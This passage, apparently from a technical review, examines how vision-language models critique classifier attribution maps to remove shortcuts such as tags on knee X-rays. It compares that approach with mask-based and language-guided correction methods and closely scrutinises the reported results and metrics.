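One pass through the 1,000 ordinary knee images takes about 16 batches, which together hold about 128 critiqued images. In 100 passes, the classifier therefore trains on each of the 256 critiqued knees about 50 times. Since 56% of the critiqued knees have a tag, a typical batch has four or five images with a tag to penalise.

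An experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that it helps to include some images with corrections in every training batch. They made 5-by-5-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules. One rule was that all four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took roughly 1,000 marked images scattered through the training set, but only 50 if every batch included some.

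### What a wrong verdict does

Suppose only two pixels in a knee X-ray matter, one on the tag and one on the joint. The derivative in the penalty is 0.5 for the tag and 0.4 for the joint. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty depends on the verdicts as follows.

| Verdicts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Tag rejected, joint accepted | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Tag accepted, joint rejected | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Both rejected | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
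| Both accepted | 0 |

The verdicts in the first row are correct, and training can reduce the penalty by making the classifier less sensitive to the tag. The verdicts in the second row are inverted, so training makes the classifier less sensitive to the joint but not to the tag. Because the classifier still has to get the labels right, it may come to rely on the tag more than before. Accepting both clusters is a milder mistake, because the image then works like an ordinary training image.

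A real tag covers many pixels, which makes the penalty smaller than this example suggests. If the same total sensitivity of 0.5 is spread evenly over 100 pixels, each has a derivative of 0.005, and the squares add up to 0.0025. This is a hundred times smaller than in the example, although brightening the whole tag has the same effect on the output. This may be one reason $\lambda$ sometimes has to be so large.

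### Lower confidence also lowers the penalty

With two classes, the penalty has a side effect that follows from the formula. Let $p$ be the probability of arthritis and $z$ the logit, here the raw score for arthritis minus the raw score for a healthy knee, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The two log probabilities change with $z$ at these rates:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\log(1-p) = -p$$

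They add up to $1-2p$. By the chain rule, the derivative inside the penalty is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The penalty is meant to reduce $\partial z/\partial x_i$, the pixel's effect on the logit. But the penalty also falls if $p$ moves towards 0.5, even if the tag affects the logit as much as before.

For example, suppose the tag is a single pixel with an effect of 0.5 on the logit, and the knee is arthritic.

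| Probability of the true class | Label term | Penalty | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 2.41 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

With $\lambda = 1$, becoming less confident raises the total loss, because the label term rises by more than the penalty falls. With $\lambda = 10$, it lowers the total loss substantially. Training can also shrink the whole logit, which reduces both factors but weakens the effect of the joint as well as the tag. A lower penalty alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier has stopped using the tag.

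The same factor makes the penalty nearly useless on images the classifier scores close to 50%. If a tag moves a knee from 45% to 55%, it decides the diagnosis, but the penalty for it is almost zero. LVLM-VA mostly avoids this problem by selecting the images on which the classifier is most certain. At 99% the factor is 0.98 in size, so the penalty has nearly its full strength. If the penalty used only the predicted class, the factor would be $1-p$, or 0.01, and such images would be the worst choice. Ross and colleagues tried that version and found that summing over classes was slightly more stable.

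### Penalties that look beyond a single point

A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. If a letter is so bright that making it slightly fainter doesn't affect the output, its derivative is zero, and so is the penalty. DeepLIFT-SHAP can still give the letter a high score, so the Critic and Judge could correctly reject it, but retraining would not reduce the classifier's reliance on it.

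Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest derivative anywhere near the image. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its penalty is

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \left\lVert A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi) \right\rVert$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $\nabla_x f$ is the list of its derivatives for all pixels, $\xi$ is a change to the image of size at most $\epsilon$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only masked pixels change. Suppose the derivative for the letter is zero at its current brightness but 0.5 when the letter is a little fainter. The original penalty is zero, whereas this one is at least $0.5\lambda$.

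Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, much as attackers look for small edits that fool a classifier. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 computes a range that must contain every possible derivative, which gives an upper limit that is often too high but never too low.

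Ghitu and colleagues compared the methods on images with known masks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with added patches | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Skin lesions with real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
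| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

At least one version of R4 clearly beat the original penalty on each dataset, but the best version varied. On the plant images, results were unstable for the original penalty and Rand-R4, with standard deviations of 21 and 29 points, compared with about one point for Cert-R4.

On the real skin lesions, the original penalty improved the worst group but lowered average group accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues concluded that the classifier had become insensitive to both masked and unmasked pixels. One would expect this kind of failure if training had shrunk the whole logit, although they didn't test for that. All three versions of R4 kept the average above 85%.

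They also argue that the original penalty works well only with a strong third term, which keeps the weights small, and that this term makes core features harder to learn. Koebler and colleagues used no such term, so LVLM-VA may be getting less from its masks than it could. R4 would be worth trying in place of the original penalty, since the Critic, the Judge and the masks could stay the same. But the certified version, Cert-R4, might be hard to use. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for the largest image network they tried, a ResNet-18, and LVLM-VA's medical classifiers use the larger ResNet50.

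### Which mask errors matter most

Masks from a language model will contain mistakes, so it matters which mistakes do the most damage. To test this, Ghitu and colleagues took the masks for the two datasets with artificial patches and enlarged them, shrank them, shifted them slightly or moved them far away.

Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because the penalty then also fell on core features. Shifting and moving them hurt too, especially where the masks were large. Shrinking them made little difference to R4. Leaving masks out was also surprisingly harmless. On the digits, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy as the share of images with masks fell, until none had them. The paper recommends putting effort into good masks rather than many masks.

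This supports the knee Judge's rule of accepting a cluster that covers both the letter and a large part of the joint, because a missing mask does little harm as long as other images have one. It also fits the weaker results with SAM's segments, which often merged the letter with the knee.

The skin prompts are riskier in this respect because the mask covers everything outside the accepted clusters. If the edge of a mole is in a rejected cluster, the effect is equivalent to enlarging the mask, and the classifier learns to ignore the border, which is one of the signs of melanoma. However, the experiments used R4, and the original loss in LVLM-VA may respond to errors differently.

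### Starting from the words

The other route doesn't need a trained classifier. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version called GALS, which starts from a short description of the task. For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, the descriptions were "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".

CLIP measures how well each description matches a training image. GALS then applies Grad-CAM to CLIP's matching score, which produces a rough map of where CLIP finds the bird. The map has only 7 by 7 cells, and GALS stretches it to the size of the image and scales its values to between 0 and 1. If $V_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$ and $y$ is the classifier's output, the penalty for one image is

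$$\lambda \sum_i \left| (1 - V_i)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

This is Ross and colleagues' idea with a graded mask and without squaring. A pixel that CLIP confidently identifies as part of a bird has weight zero, a pixel in the far background has weight one, and the others are in between. CLIP is used only before training, so the finished classifier doesn't need it.

Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on two versions of the Waterbirds data. In one, 95% of the training birds were in front of the expected background. In the other, all of them were, so the labels contained no information about whether the classifier should use the bird or the background.

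| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | GALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on expected background | Average group accuracy | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| 95% on expected background | Worst-group accuracy | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| 100% on expected background | Average group accuracy | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| 100% on expected background | Worst-group accuracy | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The improvement was small when the training set contained some exceptions and large when it had none. Methods that rebalance groups can't help when there are no exceptions, because two of the four groups are empty. CLIP on its own, with no training on the birds, had a worst-group accuracy of 43.5%. It was better at locating birds than at identifying their type, and GALS used it only to locate them.

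In another test, Petryk and colleagues reused the training images with no exceptions, but changed the descriptions to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" and scored the classifier on recognising the background. Worst-group accuracy on this task rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. The images and labels hadn't changed, so the descriptions alone had shifted the classifier towards one of the two possible tasks.

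GALS also helped with a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. In a set of food photos with noisy labels, using CLIP to locate "meat" raised accuracy in classifying five kinds of red meat from 67.4% to 71.2%. However, CLIP sometimes highlighted the wrong part of a crowded plate, and the classifier also failed to ignore the distractions in those images.

### Better maps from WeCLIP+

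*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) replaces CLIP's coarse maps with maps from WeCLIP+, a newer model for outlining things named in text. Given the word "digit" and words for the background, WeCLIP+ produces a map $M$ for every image.

Instead of penalising derivatives, they compare $M$ with a map $S$ of where the classifier finds evidence for the true class. Both maps add up to one, so the difference between them can be measured as

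$$\sum_i S_i \log \frac{S_i}{M_i}$$

The correction is large when the classifier uses regions that WeCLIP+ marks as background. For the first 11 to 13 of 30 passes through the data, the network learns only to match the WeCLIP+ maps, without using labels. After that it learns the labels as well, while the weight on matching the maps keeps rising.

On the digits with grey squares, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. The original penalty with exact masks reached 99.0%, so the automatic maps were nearly as good as perfect ones. But the background words for this dataset included "corner", "patch", "box" and "corner patch", so someone had to know about the shortcut, as with the knee prompts.

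The second dataset was harder. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were reversed in the test. The colour covers the digit, so a mask that blocks the background can't separate colour from digit. Models trained ordinarily or with the original penalty both scored 0.1%, far below guessing, because the reversed colours matched the wrong digits. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9%.

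They did this by reducing each map to a thin band around the digit's outline, which pushed the network towards using shape. The outline still has a colour, so the network could have kept using colour, and this may explain many of the wrong answers. The result shows that a map can help against a shortcut inside the core region if a person knows which part of the object carries the useful information. Here that knowledge came from the researchers' processing step, not from the vision-language model.

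### Masks for parts of an object

A mask that covers a whole bird gives no guidance about which parts of the bird to use. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, wanted to be more specific. Their method works on networks that are already trained, mainly vision transformers:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
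2. Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, looks for each concept in 30 images of the class. The method drops concepts that rarely appear.
3. Grounded-SAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training image, and the method merges the outlines into one mask.
4. Training raises the network's attribution inside the mask and lowers it outside.

Another term in the loss rewards the network for staying confident in its own prediction, which keeps its accuracy from collapsing while the attribution map changes.

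Elisha and colleagues used only 1,500 images for fine-tuning, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Across four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photos that standard models get wrong, rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points for those 500 classes and 8.0 points for classes not in the fine-tuning images. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points respectively. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos barely changed.

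The gains on unseen classes suggest that the networks learned something general about ignoring backgrounds, so a developer might not need to write a rule for every class.

The evidence that parts work better than whole objects is weaker. ViT-B, one of the models, started at 16.1% on ImageNet-A and reached 24.1% with masks of whole objects and 26.1% with masks of concepts, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the concepts. In the paper's separate test of the loss, the concept masks reached 24.1% from the same starting point. The two results for concept masks therefore differ by 2 points, which is also the difference between concept masks and whole-object masks in the first comparison.

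That second test also shows that the term that lowers attribution outside the mask matters more than the term that raises it inside. Without the first term, ViT-B reached only 19.1% on ImageNet-A. Removing the second left accuracy at 24.1%, but lowered it by about two points on artistic pictures. This mostly supports Ross and colleagues' decision to penalise only the irrelevant regions.

Having a language model write the rules saves an expert's time, but it can introduce shortcuts into them. Elisha and colleagues point out that useful evidence may lie outside the object, such as water for ducks. A mask that includes the water would teach a waterbird classifier to rely on the feature that GALS was meant to remove. Similarly, a language model asked what usually appears in X-rays of healthy knees might list the letter "R", which a radiologist would presumably never give as a sign of a healthy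 knee.

### Guidance without any mask

Language can also influence training without pointing to any region of the image. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. In the explicit version, a language model turns each class description into a vector, and training encourages the image network to represent images as being as similar to one another as their class descriptions are. The implicit version uses no descriptions and places a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and its final layer.

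On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land, the worst group, rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with the explicit version and 20.2% with the implicit one, so about four out of five were still misclassified. A description of a waterbird contains nothing about which pixels to ignore, and if most waterbirds in the training set are on water, a network can match the description by recognising the water. These classifiers started from a much lower accuracy than those in the GALS experiments, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

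### When it helps to ask the classifier first

No experiment in these papers compares the two routes directly. Several of the papers use digits with grey squares, but their scores can't be compared across papers. The original penalty scored 99.0% in Yang and colleagues' comparison and 92.2% in that of Ghitu and colleagues, who used a different network. The choice between the routes therefore has to be based mostly on what can go wrong with each.

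A critique can fail because the attribution map doesn't show the shortcut, because a cluster mixes the shortcut with something useful, or because the Critic or Judge gets the verdict wrong. A mask made directly from words avoids the first problem, since it doesn't depend on the classifier's behaviour. But its quality depends on how well the vision-language model can find the object, and general models have been trained on many images of birds but probably very few of narrowed joint spaces.

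The routes also differ in how well they guard against a second shortcut once the first is gone. LVLM-VA makes its masks once, from the original classifier. On the knee images they cover only the letters, so the retrained classifier could switch to another shortcut that the first attribution maps didn't show. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any method that masks some shortcuts and misses others. GALS discourages the classifier from using any of the background from the start, which blocks a second background shortcut as well as the first but may also remove useful background information.

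Cost matters little for small datasets. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens in November 2025. If the Critic and Judge together read 5,000 tokens per image (an assumption), the 256 knee images cost about $3, plus the charge for the written answers. At the same rate, all 48,000 training images in the digit dataset would have cost about $600. GALS runs CLIP on every training image, but CLIP is small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer. Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning needed few images for training, but checking the concepts on 30 images from each of 500 classes required running Grounded-SAM on 15,000 images.

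LVLM-VA keeps its costs low by selecting images based on the classifier's certainty, and this selection doesn't require an attribution map. A developer could select 256 images the same way and have Grounded-SAM outline the object in each.

The attribution map is most useful when nobody can outline the core features. On a knee X-ray, the map narrows the problem to a few regions that the classifier uses, and the Critic only has to reject the ones that are clearly wrong. The map can also show that a classifier already ignores the letters and needs no correction, whereas GALS would penalise the background regardless.

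The map adds less on the skin images. The Critic rejects nearly everything except the lesion, so a tool that outlines the lesion directly would produce nearly the same result, and its mask might follow the lesion's border better than a cluster does.

The knee experiment could also have used a simpler method. Its prompts already named the letters, so a tool such as Grounded-SAM could have searched for "letter" and masked whatever it found. If this worked on X-rays, the masks would fit the letters closely and there would be no need for clusters, a Critic or a Judge. Koebler and colleagues tested SAM only as a way to divide the image for the Critic. They did not compare their method with a direct search for the letters, so it is hard to know how much the critique contributed to the correction.

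## Does a classifier improve when it is trained on these critiques?

Koebler and colleagues retrained three classifiers on the verdicts of the Critic and Judge, and all three improved on the images where the shortcut had caused errors. The digit classifier performed almost as well as it can with exact masks, but the two medical classifiers still misclassified most images in their worst-performing groups.

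| | Digits (DecoyMNIST) | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0 to 9 | Benign, malignant | No osteoarthritis, moderate osteoarthritis |
| Shortcut | Shade of a grey square | Coloured bandage | Letter "L" or "R" |
| Training images | 48,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| Critiqued images | 256 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Classifier | Small fully connected network | ResNet50 | ResNet50 |

### Digits with a grey square

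In DecoyMNIST's training images, the brightness of the grey corner square, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), depends on the digit $k$:

$$\text{brightness} = 255 - 25k$$

A 0 therefore has a white square, a 4 has a square with a brightness of 155, and a 9 has a dark square with a brightness of 30. In the test images, the square's brightness is random. A network that used only the square could classify every training image correctly, but it would be right on only about one in ten test images.

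The square matches the digit in every training image, so methods that rebalance groups have no exceptions to work with. Koebler and colleagues instead compared LVLM-VA with two extremes: the original network, uncorrected, and a network retrained with exact masks of the squares and the same loss function. Exact masks were readily available here because software placed the squares, but on real images someone would have to draw them.

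They measured accuracy on 10,000 test images and also an alignment score, which is the average share of attribution that lies outside the square:

$$\mu = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_i A_{ni}\,|\phi_{ni}|}{\sum_i |\phi_{ni}|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $\phi_{ni}$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in image $n$, and $A_{ni}$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the attributions in one image are 3 and −1 inside the square and 5 and −1 outside it. Their absolute values add up to 10, and 6 of that comes from outside the square, so the image scores 0.6.

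Both measures rose as Koebler and colleagues increased the penalty weight $\lambda$, and they came close to the results with exact masks. This took critiques of only about 0.5% of the training images, although each pass through the training set repeated every critiqued image about 23 times. At a weight of 100,000 accuracy collapsed. (The caption of Koebler and colleagues' chart also puts the near-perfect results at 100,000, so it isn't clear exactly where the best weight lies.)

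They describe this collapse only for accuracy. A network could have a high alignment score while getting most digits wrong, because everything outside the square counts as aligned, including the empty background. Since the square is small, even an attribution map spread evenly over the whole image would score close to 1.

The score also comes from DeepLIFT-SHAP, the same method that produced the clusters, and the retraining penalizes a closely related quantity. In a linear network, a pixel's attribution is its derivative multiplied by its difference from the reference image. The penalty shrinks the derivatives inside the square, so it lowers the attribution there almost by construction. The test accuracy is much better evidence, because a network can't do well on images with squares of random brightness by relying on the square.

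### Skin lesions and knees

The skin images come from a public collection run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and the bandages in them are real. The training set has 1,800 images per class. Half of the benign images show a bandage, but only ten of the malignant ones do. As a result, 99% of the training images with a bandage are benign, and a classifier that labelled every image with a bandage benign and every other image malignant would be right on 75% of the training set.

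The letters on the knee X-rays were added artificially, to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In both test sets, the shortcut is equally common in the two classes, so it does not help predict the diagnosis.

Each classifier trained for 100 passes through its data, then for another 100 with the critiques. Koebler and colleagues ran the correction with seven random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the images, and averaged the results. The last row of the table follows from the other two rows.

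| | Knee, before | Knee, after | Skin, before | Skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Average group accuracy | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| Average of the other three groups | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The rise in worst-group accuracy is unlikely to be chance. The standard deviations across runs were 0.06 for the knees and 0.09 for the skin lesions, and both improvements passed a significance test that seven runs can pass only if nearly all of them improve. Average accuracy rose by less than 0.01 on both datasets, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.020.

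The seven runs probably all started from the same classifier. Koebler and colleagues give no standard deviation for the original knee model, and its scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (3 out of 100 and 235 out of 400), as a single model's would. If they did start from the same classifier, the runs show that the correction works repeatedly on that one. Another classifier, trained on the same images with a different seed, might rely on the tag more or less heavily and respond differently.

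Accuracy on both worst groups remains below one half, which is what guessing would achieve with two classes. The original knee classifier did worst on arthritic knees with a tag. If that is still the worst group, the retrained classifier labels about 81 of every 100 such knees as healthy, instead of 97. A radiologist would still have to ignore its answer whenever the film had a tag. Using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o increased the gain only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.20.

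The other three groups lost accuracy. In the knee test set, the worst group gained about 16 correct answers, while the other groups together lost about 13. A successful correction is likely to cause some loss, because the original classifier got many tagged healthy knees right by relying on the tag. Without relying on the tag, it has to recognise a healthy joint, which it does poorly.

Retraining may instead have made the classifier more likely to answer "arthritis" for every image. That would also have improved accuracy on the arthritic groups and lowered it on the healthy ones, with little change in the average. Moving the threshold at which the classifier answers "arthritis" could do the same without any critiques. Accuracy on untagged healthy knees would help to tell the two explanations apart, since a correction aimed at the tag should leave it roughly unchanged, but Koebler and colleagues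 publish only the average and the worst group. The digit experiment makes a general shift towards one answer less likely as the explanation, because such a shift can't produce high accuracy on ten classes.

Koebler and colleagues compared LVLM-VA with exact masks only on the digits, although the positions of the added letters should also be available for the knees. It would have helped to know whether exact masks raised the worst group of knees to, say, 0.60, which would make the critiques the weak point, or only to 0.20, which would point to the retraining. The paper also doesn't report a run with the extra 100 passes but without the penalty. This probably matters less, because more than half of the critiqued knees have a tag and nearly all of the tagged ones are healthy, so repeating them without a penalty should, if anything, strengthen the shortcut.

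### Three rival methods

Koebler and colleagues compared LVLM-VA with three methods that aim for equal accuracy across groups. The methods differ in how much someone has to know about the images.

Group subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one. It requires someone to mark whether each training image has the shortcut.

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set of images, and it needs group labels for the images from which that set is drawn. It assumes that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight.

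Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images that a first model gets wrong. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that this method needs no group labels for the training images but still needs them for a small validation set.

| Method | Knee, worst group | Knee, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average |
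|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.03 | 0.588 | 0.23 | 0.740 |
| LVLM-VA | 0.19 | 0.595 | 0.45 | 0.749 |
| Group subsampling | 0.35 | 0.487 | 0.51 | 0.638 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.18 | 0.687 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.05 | 0.569 | 0.31 | 0.724 |

Deep Feature Reweighting made both classifiers worse. Just Train Twice helped the worst group somewhat on the skin images but hardly at all on the knee images. Subsampling had the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, although this is stated in the paper's main text only for the knee images.

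Subsampling also had the lowest average on both datasets, probably because it left so few images to train on. The smallest group in the skin training set has ten images, so subsampling keeps 40 out of 3,600. In the knee dataset, it keeps about 50 out of 1,000 if the classes are equally large.

Unlike subsampling, LVLM-VA needs no group labels for training, which saves the work of going through the images and marking the ones that contain the shortcut. Someone still has to know about the shortcut, as with subsampling, because LVLM-VA's prompts name it.

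It may also have needed group labels to choose the penalty weight. Koebler and colleagues don't say which images or measure they used to choose it for the medical data. If they used worst-group accuracy, someone must have marked the tags in those images. If they chose it on the test set, as their chart for the digits might suggest, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

### Which result would a user prefer?

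Koebler and colleagues aimed to raise worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. Of the four methods, only LVLM-VA achieves this. They consider subsampling's loss of overall accuracy too large for most applications.

They are clearly right to reject subsampling on the knee images. Half of the test images are healthy, so subsampling's average accuracy of 0.487 is no better than random guessing. Guessing would be right about half the time in every group, and with 100 images in each of the four groups, its worst-group accuracy would typically be around 0.45. That is higher than subsampling's 0.35 and far higher than LVLM-VA's 0.19. Worst-group accuracy can therefore make a useless classifier look like the best one, so it is only meaningful alongside the average.

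The skin result is less clear. Compared with LVLM-VA, subsampling gets about 6 more images right per 100 in the worst group and about 17 fewer in each of the other three. If the groups are equally large and both methods have the same worst group, a user would prefer subsampling only if they considered a mistake in that group at least about eight times as bad as a mistake elsewhere.

Without separate figures for each group, LVLM-VA looks like a safer choice than subsampling. There is some case for subsampling, because the original classifier's worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage, and missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. But malignant lesions without a bandage are one of the other three groups, and subsampling may miss more of those.

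For the knees, most users would probably want neither. A clinic that knows about the letters could cover them before running the classifier, much as Kuhn and colleagues deleted the patches that contained them.

### Comparisons from 2026

No one seems to have published an independent replication of LVLM-VA yet. The closest thing to an outside check is Delzer and Bender's (2026) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares other correction methods. Several of their datasets closely resemble the knee data, with 1,000 images and a shortcut in 50% of one class and 2% of the other. After they set aside a fifth of the images for validation, the smallest group had eight training images and two validation images.

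In one of these datasets, the task is to tell whether a person in a photo is smiling. Every photo has a watermark in the corner. The watermark is mostly opaque in half of the unsmiling photos but in only 2% of the smiling ones. The original classifier, a ResNet-18, scored almost the same as Koebler and colleagues' knee classifier.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
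| Original classifier | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 1.5% | 58.2% |
| Group DRO | 42.7% | 64.0% |
| RR-ClArC | 65.4% | 80.5% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 84.4% | 86.6% |

Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups on which the classifier does worst. RR-ClArC is similar to the penalty in LVLM-VA, but it finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the watermark and penalises sensitivity to that direction instead of to particular pixels.

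Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation edits each photo just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the person's expression has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the edited photo to the training set with its original label, which gives more examples to the groups that have too few.

These results suggest that a correction can achieve more than the modest gain on the knees, even when the training set is small and has few exceptions. But the other methods might not beat LVLM-VA there, because a smile is probably easier to learn than the signs of arthritis, and these methods had more help. Group DRO and RR-ClArC used correct labels for the watermark, and the teacher in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was a model trained on unbiased data, used in place of a human expert. Bender also helped to develop Counterfactual Knowledge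 Distillation, which performed best, so the study isn't a fully independent test of it. On one set of tissue images, that method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Delzer and Bender's experiments also help explain why Deep Feature Reweighting did so badly in Koebler and colleagues' comparison. With eight images per group, it had only 32 images for retraining the last layer, all from the original training set. The classifier had usually memorised these images, so there were almost no errors to learn from. On a dataset with 93 images per group, the same method raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. The skin training set has only ten malignant images with a bandage, so LVLM-VA's advantage over this method might shrink or disappear with more data.

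On the other hand, the study supports the case for methods that don't need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering attribution maps, but they couldn't get usable labels for the smiling photos in the table.

Gowda and colleagues report that language can help without critiques or group labels. Their classifier had learned to rely on hair colour in photos of celebrities. Matching its image representations to class descriptions improved results by 22% for blond men and 70% for non-blond women, two groups that were missing from the training set. The method also improved results on Waterbirds, though by much less in the worst group.

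Choosing the settings for any of these methods is difficult when so few images contradict the shortcut. If the smallest group has two validation images, one lucky answer raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that the settings with the best validation score were sometimes far from the best on the test set, especially for methods with many settings. LVLM-VA has several, including the penalty weight, the number of clusters and the wording of the prompts. A hospital with only a dozen tagged arthritic knees would have little data for choosing them.

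## How often are the critiques right?

Koebler and colleagues measured the verdict accuracy of five models, used as Critic and Judge, on the knee clusters that contain a letter. For three of the models, they also retrained the classifier on the verdicts and measured how far worst-group accuracy rose from its original 0.03.

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
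| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 | 0.46 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 have downloadable weights, so a hospital could in principle run them without sending X-rays to an outside company. Llama 4 Scout did as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.86 in a separate test with seven clusters, so a difference of 0.01 isn't meaningful. Size alone doesn't make a model a good critic, since Qwen3's Critic has 235 billion parameters and missed more than half of the letters.

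Each score depends on two models, and an error by either can cause a wrong verdict. The Critic is the more likely source of error, because even weak models can easily turn prose into labels. In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a study of bone X-rays, GPT-4o-mini extracted findings from written reports and agreed with radiologists' reading of the same text in 598 of 600 comparisons. Its score of 0.42 on the knees is therefore probably due to what it missed in the images.

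### Why poor critiques still helped

GPT-4o-mini got fewer than half of these verdicts right, yet the classifier still improved. If 0.42 means that it rejected 42% of the clusters containing a letter, the improvement isn't very surprising. About 143 of the 256 critiqued knees have a tag, so roughly 60 of them would get a correct mask. Each training batch includes eight critiqued images, so almost nine batches out of ten would contain at least one masked letter. The "R"s look much alike, so what the classifier learns from the masked letters should carry over to the rest. An image with a missed letter is an ordinary training image, and Ghitu and colleagues found that missing masks do little harm.

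The gains are also about a fifth of verdict accuracy for all three models. I wouldn't rely on this pattern, because there are only three points and the standard deviations across seven runs were 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5.

The GPT-5 result is the most informative because worst-group accuracy reached only 0.23 even with a perfect score. Finding more of the letters therefore can't fix this classifier. The remaining problem may be the penalty, the small training set or masks that also cover useful parts of the knee.

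Some of GPT-4o-mini's gain may also be unrelated to the critiques, if retraining simply made the classifier predict "arthritis" more often. Retraining with the same number of masks on randomly chosen clusters would test this, but Koebler and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Two definitions of verdict accuracy

The main paper describes verdict accuracy as whether a cluster that the models flagged as spurious really contains part of the shortcut. Statisticians call this precision. According to the supplement by Koebler and colleagues, it is the proportion of clusters overlapping the shortcut that the models correctly classified as spurious, which is recall. In symbols,

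$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of shortcut clusters the models rejected, $FP$ is the number of other clusters they rejected, and $FN$ is the number of shortcut clusters they accepted. The two can differ enormously, but the same figures appear under both descriptions.

If each of the 143 tagged knees has exactly one cluster containing the letter, then 1,649 of the 1,792 clusters (seven for each of the 256 images) contain no letter. The three critics below are invented.

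| Critic | Shortcut clusters rejected | Other clusters rejected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 143 | 1,649 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Makes a few mistakes | 124 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Rejects only the most obvious letters | 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The critic that rejects every cluster has perfect recall, but because every pixel belongs to some cluster, its masks cover the whole image, including the joint. Retraining with them would penalise the classifier for using any part of the knee. Recall also leaves out the verdicts on the 113 untagged images, because those images contain no shortcut clusters.

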